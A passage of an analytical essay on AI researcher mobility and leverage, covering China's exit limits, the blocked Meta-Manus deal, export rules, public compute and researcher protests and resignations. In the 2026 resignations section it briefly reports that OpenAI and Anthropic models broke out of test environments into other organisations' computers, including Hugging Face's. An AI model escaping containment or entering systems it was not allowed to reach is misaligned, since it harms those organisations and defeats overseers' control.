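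DeepSeek may not have needed the protection. The first Hoover study found 31 people who had worked on all five DeepSeek papers published by early 2025, and the update found 31 who had worked on all seven published by April 2026. Anyone who worked on all seven also worked on the first five, so unless the matching changed, these are the same 31 people. Some may have left and still received credit for earlier work, but there is little sign that foreign companies were hiring away much of DeepSeek's core team before the government stepped in.

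The limits could work against China's interests. Bloomberg's reporters expect them to make ambitious researchers choose between staying in China for good and leaving early in their careers, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Researchers abroad who are thinking of returning to found a company, as Yang Zhilin did, would also have to consider that they might lose the freedom to travel if it succeeds. There are no figures yet on whether either effect has begun.

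### How China undid the Manus purchase

Manus is the clearest case of a government reversing a deal over AI talent. The company began in Beijing, then moved its headquarters to Singapore, reduced its Chinese staff and focused on foreign customers. Chinese start-ups have often made such moves to raise foreign money and escape Chinese rules. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, promising that no Chinese owners would remain and that the company would stop operating in China.

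China's commerce ministry said in January that it would investigate Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus. In March the authorities reportedly barred Manus's chief executive from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told everyone involved to withdraw. According to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), the statement was one line long and gave no reasons. Meta said the deal had complied fully with the law.

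The agency blocked Meta's purchase of Manus under China's 2021 rules on foreign investment. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, thinks this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase of an AI company under those rules. The review has three stages and can take up to 105 working days, or longer in special cases. The rules define control to include the ability to influence a company's personnel or technology, so they might also cover licence-and-hire deals, which most competition authorities have struggled to reach. Zhou thinks the move to Singapore failed to protect Manus because officials looked at where its founders, engineers and technology had come from rather than where it was registered. He also thinks officials may have seen the move as an attempt to evade Chinese law.

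Meta then had to separate from Manus. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported in June that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus. In August, Manus said it would delete data that some users had created since 29 December 2025, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Manus became independent again on 1 September, with its three founders back in charge. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reports that Tencent and other earlier shareholders bought it back for $2 billion.

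No American court could order Groq's engineers to go back, but China got Manus's founders back to their company within nine months of the sale. This was easier than it would be elsewhere because the team was still together, rich shareholders were willing to refund the price, and the government's ability to stop a chief executive from leaving the country gave it unusual bargaining power. It is less clear whether the founders wanted to return.

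The ban did not change who can build a frontier model. Manus used other companies' models. Meta released Muse Spark three weeks before the ban and Muse Wonder about a month after the separation was complete. The ban's main effect will probably be on later deals. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that it could deter other American companies from trying something similar. Founders who hope to sell to an American company may start in Singapore or California, in which case China would lose the team years earlier.

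### Sharing knowledge as an export

American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States as an export to the employee's home country, so the company may need a licence. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule does not cover American citizens, permanent residents, or research that is already public.

In January 2025 the Biden administration added the parameters of the most powerful closed models to the list of controlled technology. In May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The list still covered much of the know-how for designing and making advanced chips, but it did not generally cover how to train a language model, such as how to choose a learning rate or recover from a loss spike.

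A government could add that craft to the list, but this would be hard to enforce and burdensome to comply with. A developer with 1,000 researchers, 300 of them on temporary visas from restricted countries, would need 300 licences or have to keep nearly a third of its researchers away from its best work. The rule would also miss many of the people it was meant for. A Chinese-born researcher with a green card, which many of the 87 who stayed probably have, could learn everything and later take it to Shanghai. China faces the same difficulty. Song and Guan warn that a conversation, a shared login or a laptop could count as an export of controlled technology under Chinese rules, but customs officers cannot inspect conversations.

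### Public compute

If researchers follow chips, a government could attract them by supplying chips. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, in 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. Anthropic had about 240 H100 equivalents per employee, on the rough estimate given earlier. At that rate, Isambard-AI could supply about 23 people. The European Union has planned "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. One of those could supply about 420 people at the same rate, and would have about 8% of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

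Machines like these are useful to universities, which otherwise have very little computing power, and they may keep some researchers in public work. They are too small to keep a developer at the frontier, but they can help one start. When Mistral's founders described their first model in 2023, they thanked the operators of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, as well as the company that rented them chips. This is the best available example of government computing power helping people who had left a large developer to build a competitive model. Mistral then needed private money to continue.

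### The cases for openness and for restriction

Supporters of openness point out that immigrants have contributed much to the American lead. Of the researchers working at American institutions in the 2019 NeurIPS sample, 31% had earned their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in India and Europe. Sheehan and Zhuang want the government to offer foreign students research grants and more certainty about visas, and to train more Americans. They warn that if researchers stopped coming from China, or the flow reversed, the United States would struggle to train and attract enough people to replace them.

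Supporters of restriction can reply that American universities and companies are training their own competitors, because the few researchers who go home take a lot of expertise with them. The 80 DeepSeek authors with some American experience were the most cited in the group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them are now in China.

Suppose a researcher who trains in China is worth 1 to Chinese AI, and one who trains in America and returns is worth *k*. If the United States admits 100 Chinese researchers, of whom 87 stay and ten return, China gets 10*k*. If it turns them all away, China gets up to 100 researchers worth 1 each. Admitting them therefore helps China more than excluding them only if *k* is above 10, or above 5 if half of those turned away would have gone to Canada or Britain. Admitting them also gives the United States 87 researchers it would not otherwise have.

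A *k* of 10 is hard to believe for an ordinary researcher. It is easier to believe for a founder, because one person who starts a company like Moonshot may matter more than dozens of good engineers. But a country can't know in advance which students will become founders. It is also unclear whether American training is what makes them successful. Liang founded DeepSeek without it, if the published accounts of his career are right.

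The calculation understates the case for restriction because it treats every researcher as a student, while the people who know the most recent methods are experienced staff at a handful of companies. A government that limited only these employees' moves, for a short time, would lose few immigrants and protect the most valuable knowledge. China is doing something close to this with its own AI staff. The argument against both policies is that people who expect such limits have a reason not to take those jobs in a country that imposes them.

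### Whether any of this has changed who can build

American openness to foreign researchers has probably mattered most, although it began long before anyone trained a frontier model. More than two-thirds of the leading AI authors at American institutions in 2019 came from abroad, and it is hard to see how three American companies would now lead the field without them. This is the result of decades of admissions, so a government cannot copy or undo it quickly. The 87 researchers who stayed are still in the United States, regardless of any change to new visas.

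The newer measures have not visibly added or removed a frontier developer. The same three companies lead, and American visa policy has not stopped them from hiring the people they want. The exit limits and the Manus ban are less than a year old, and they protect Chinese developers that were already keeping most of their core staff. The fall in arrivals could matter more in the long run, because researchers who would have come as students in 2025 would have been experienced staff by the early 2030s. Many of them will now gain that experience in China, where dozens of companies can employ them.

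## Researchers' own power to leave or refuse

Government measures have not visibly changed who builds frontier models, but researchers may have some power of their own. If a company cannot train its next model without a few hundred people, those people could refuse to work on it, or stay only if the company behaves as they think it should.

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that unhappy members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers take complaints more seriously when they come from people who could go elsewhere. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality often go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

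Researchers can restrain a developer only if the company needs them, it can't soon replace them, enough of them act together, and no competitor takes up the work they refuse to do.

### The OpenAI revolt of 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, so the directors did not need the consent of investors or staff. Three days later Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to run a new research laboratory. Employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. About 500 of the roughly 770 employees signed at first, and the number soon passed 700. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal, and only one of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat.

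The threat worked because Microsoft was ready to hire everyone. In their letter, the staff cited Microsoft's assurance that it had jobs for all OpenAI employees, and Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly promised to match their pay. Microsoft also owned the data centres where OpenAI trained its models and had rights to much of its technology. The staff could have continued nearly the same work, on the same kind of machines, under the same leader. If their only alternatives had been to scatter among other employers or found a start-up without chips, the board might have waited for them to give up.

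Many of the employees who signed were protecting their savings as well as supporting their leader. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale.

The revolt shows that staff who act together can overturn a decision within days. It is weak evidence that staff can slow a company down, because they wanted the work to continue and their threat depended on another firm taking the work over. They also used their power against the directors, whose job was to restrain the company's management.

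### Who left over safety in 2026

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers in charge of safety work publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. More left after the summer, when the two companies disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' computers, including Hugging Face's.

| Researcher | Employer and work | Reason for leaving | Next employer |
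|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, led a safety research team | Competition makes every developer spend too little on safety, and outsiders can't see what happens inside | METR, which evaluates AI models |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, and OpenAI before that, research on training models | Both companies are racing towards AI that improves itself | None reported at the time |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind, AI safety | Safeguards and public oversight are falling behind | METR |
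| David Robinson | OpenAI, led transparency work on the safety team | The company hurries from launch to launch without enough care | None reported at the time |

Four people are a tiny share of the 20,900 technical staff whom Zeki tracked at ten companies. If 9% of them leave each year, as at large technology companies, about 1,900 would have left anyway. Three of the four worked on safety rather than on making models more capable, so losing them would not delay the next model. The people most willing to refuse may be the ones a company needs least to keep building models.

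Coxon's resignation had far more effect on public opinion than on Anthropic's staffing. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Two senior colleagues then backed him without leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). His colleagues' support made Coxon's warning harder to ignore, because Anthropic could have dismissed Coxon as someone who had been there for only four months but could not say that of Hubinger.

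Within days, Dario Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for the industry to slow down. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes public attention to AI risk surging after Coxon's post and rising further with the chief executives' calls. It is hard to know how much Coxon influenced the executives, because the break-ins had already alarmed them. OpenAI also cancelled the launch of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, around the time Robinson left, but *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to the model failing the company's own safety tests. OpenAI was selling a newer Astra by mid-November.

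### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On 28 July 2026, before those resignations, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated research might advance AI faster than anyone could understand or control it, and that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research.

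The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet, and did not threaten to leave. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many of them didn't want a pause but wanted one to be possible. For a pause to be possible, a developer would need some way to check that its competitors had slowed down too.

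Company leaders also backed the statement, so it is misleading to see it as staff putting pressure on their bosses. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman as saying that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The companies were asking for a rule that would bind their competitors as well as themselves.

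The government gave them little of what they wanted. President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after the chief executives' September appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, told the companies to slow down by themselves if they were worried, and argued that liability for harmful products should discipline them instead of official approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). On 29 September the White House announced a voluntary accord with the industry, which the vice president presented as better than regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These measures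 provide oversight of each company but do not control the pace of the industry as a whole.

The companies did not slow down much either. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and testing while they investigated the break-ins. But on 28 August, a month after the statement, OpenAI started training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than any it had released. In November Amodei proposed a law that would, among other things, make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. No such law exists yet.

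### Speaking up inside a company

Researchers have had more success with their employers' politics. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, late in the process, a bill in California on independent audits. Employees told Curi that they had helped change the company's attitude to regulation. OpenAI said that it based its positions on what it saw in its own technology, and people close to several companies said that executives were also adapting to a public backlash.

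Both accounts could be true. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that AI chief executives have to take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. That fits Hirschman's idea that the possibility of exit strengthens voice. But for a developer, giving up a training run would be a far larger concession than backing a state bill, and there is no good example yet of researchers winning one of that size.

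On 1 October OpenAI announced that it had also fired three outspoken employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson told CBS News that they had mishandled sensitive information and broken company policy (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The three denied leaking to the press and alleged that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI denied the allegation. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence.

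The dismissals could discourage others whichever account is true. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They are hardly neutral, but their explanation is plausible. Cautious employees who don't know which conduct is grounds for dismissal will avoid anything that might be.

### What refusal costs, and how people act together

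Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares vested, or became his to keep. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that employees have to stay for six months before any shares vest. People who have stayed longer can lose much more by leaving. A researcher with a four-year grant worth $6 million, or $1.5 million a year (about OpenAI's reported average for 2025), would give up $4.5 million by leaving after one year. A rich competitor may cover that, but METR can't, and nobody pays people to stop working on AI. Unvested shares therefore discourage people from leaving the industry more than from changing companies within it.

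Until 2024 OpenAI went further, asking departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing even shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring over safety, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported the terms, OpenAI dropped them and released former staff from their promises. Coxon still held OpenAI shares when he called the company irresponsible, which would have been far riskier under the old terms.

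High costs also make it harder to act together. Suppose a researcher would value a successful refusal at *b*, would lose *c* if it failed, and thinks it will succeed with probability *p*. Joining is worthwhile if

p > c / (b + c)

If she would lose three times as much from failure as she would gain from success, she needs to be more than 75% sure that enough colleagues will join. If another employer promises to match her pay, so that she would lose only a third as much as she would gain, 25% is enough. Microsoft made such an offer to all of OpenAI's employees in 2023. The formula makes collective refusal look easier than it is, because colleagues who keep working also benefit if the refusal succeeds, so some will leave the risk to others.

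Open letters can raise *p* by showing each person how many others agree. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. But a signature on a request to the government is weak evidence that the signer would walk out. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed risked much less than the 700 who threatened to resign in 2023, and they made up a smaller share of the company, which had since grown to thousands of people.

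### Whether someone else would do the work

Refusal has sometimes changed what one company does without stopping the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract, and Palantir and others continued the programme.

Something similar happened early in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their leaders to refuse too (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). Both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to accept the arrangement Anthropic had turned down (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

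Work on frontier models is even easier to continue elsewhere, because the leading developers are so close in capability. If everyone at the leading company stopped work, the frontier would stop advancing only until the next company caught up, which took a few weeks in the autumn of 2026. If staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all stopped, the delay might last for months, until SpaceXAI, Meta or a Chinese developer caught up. Researchers would need to refuse at more than one company, and probably in more than one country, to delay progress by much.

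Benton (2026) adds in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that companies that agreed to hold back together would currently risk breaking antitrust law. Workers may have more freedom than their employers to act together, since American law exempts much of their joint action to improve their pay and conditions from antitrust rules. It is unclear whether the exemption would cover refusing to build something because it is dangerous to everyone else.

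AI may also reduce the number of people a company can't do without. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code. In the earlier example of a developer with 1,000 researchers and enough AI to do the work of 3,000 more, a walkout by 300 researchers would cut its research labour by 7.5%, compared with 30% if it had no AI. Researchers whose tasks AI still couldn't do would have more power than before, but only until AI could do them too, so those who plan to use that power have a reason to act soon.

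### Whether cautious researchers should stay

The strongest argument against leaving in protest is that it removes cautious researchers from the companies that need them. Suppose 200 of a developer's researchers would refuse to work on a model they thought dangerous, and 150 refusals would be enough to stop it. If 60 of the 200 resign one at a time, and the company replaces them with people who have no such doubts, the remaining 140 are too few to stop the model.

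In 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling AI much smarter than people, left in the same week, and the company broke up the team. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic. He stayed in the industry, but OpenAI lost a cautious researcher. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI three years earlier, and one result was another company competing to build frontier AI.

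Many safety researchers who stay think that less conscientious people would take their place, according to Benton. They may be right, but the same reasoning could justify staying through almost anything. Hirschman saw this in American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. The worse things got, the more important they thought it was to have someone sensible on the inside.

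Moving to an outside evaluator avoids part of the problem, because the researcher stops helping to build the models but keeps influence over them. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in with OpenAI's cooperation, and Korbak was its technical contact inside the company. Benton and Engels will now do that kind of work from the outside, but they will depend on people in Korbak's old position to tell them what is going on.
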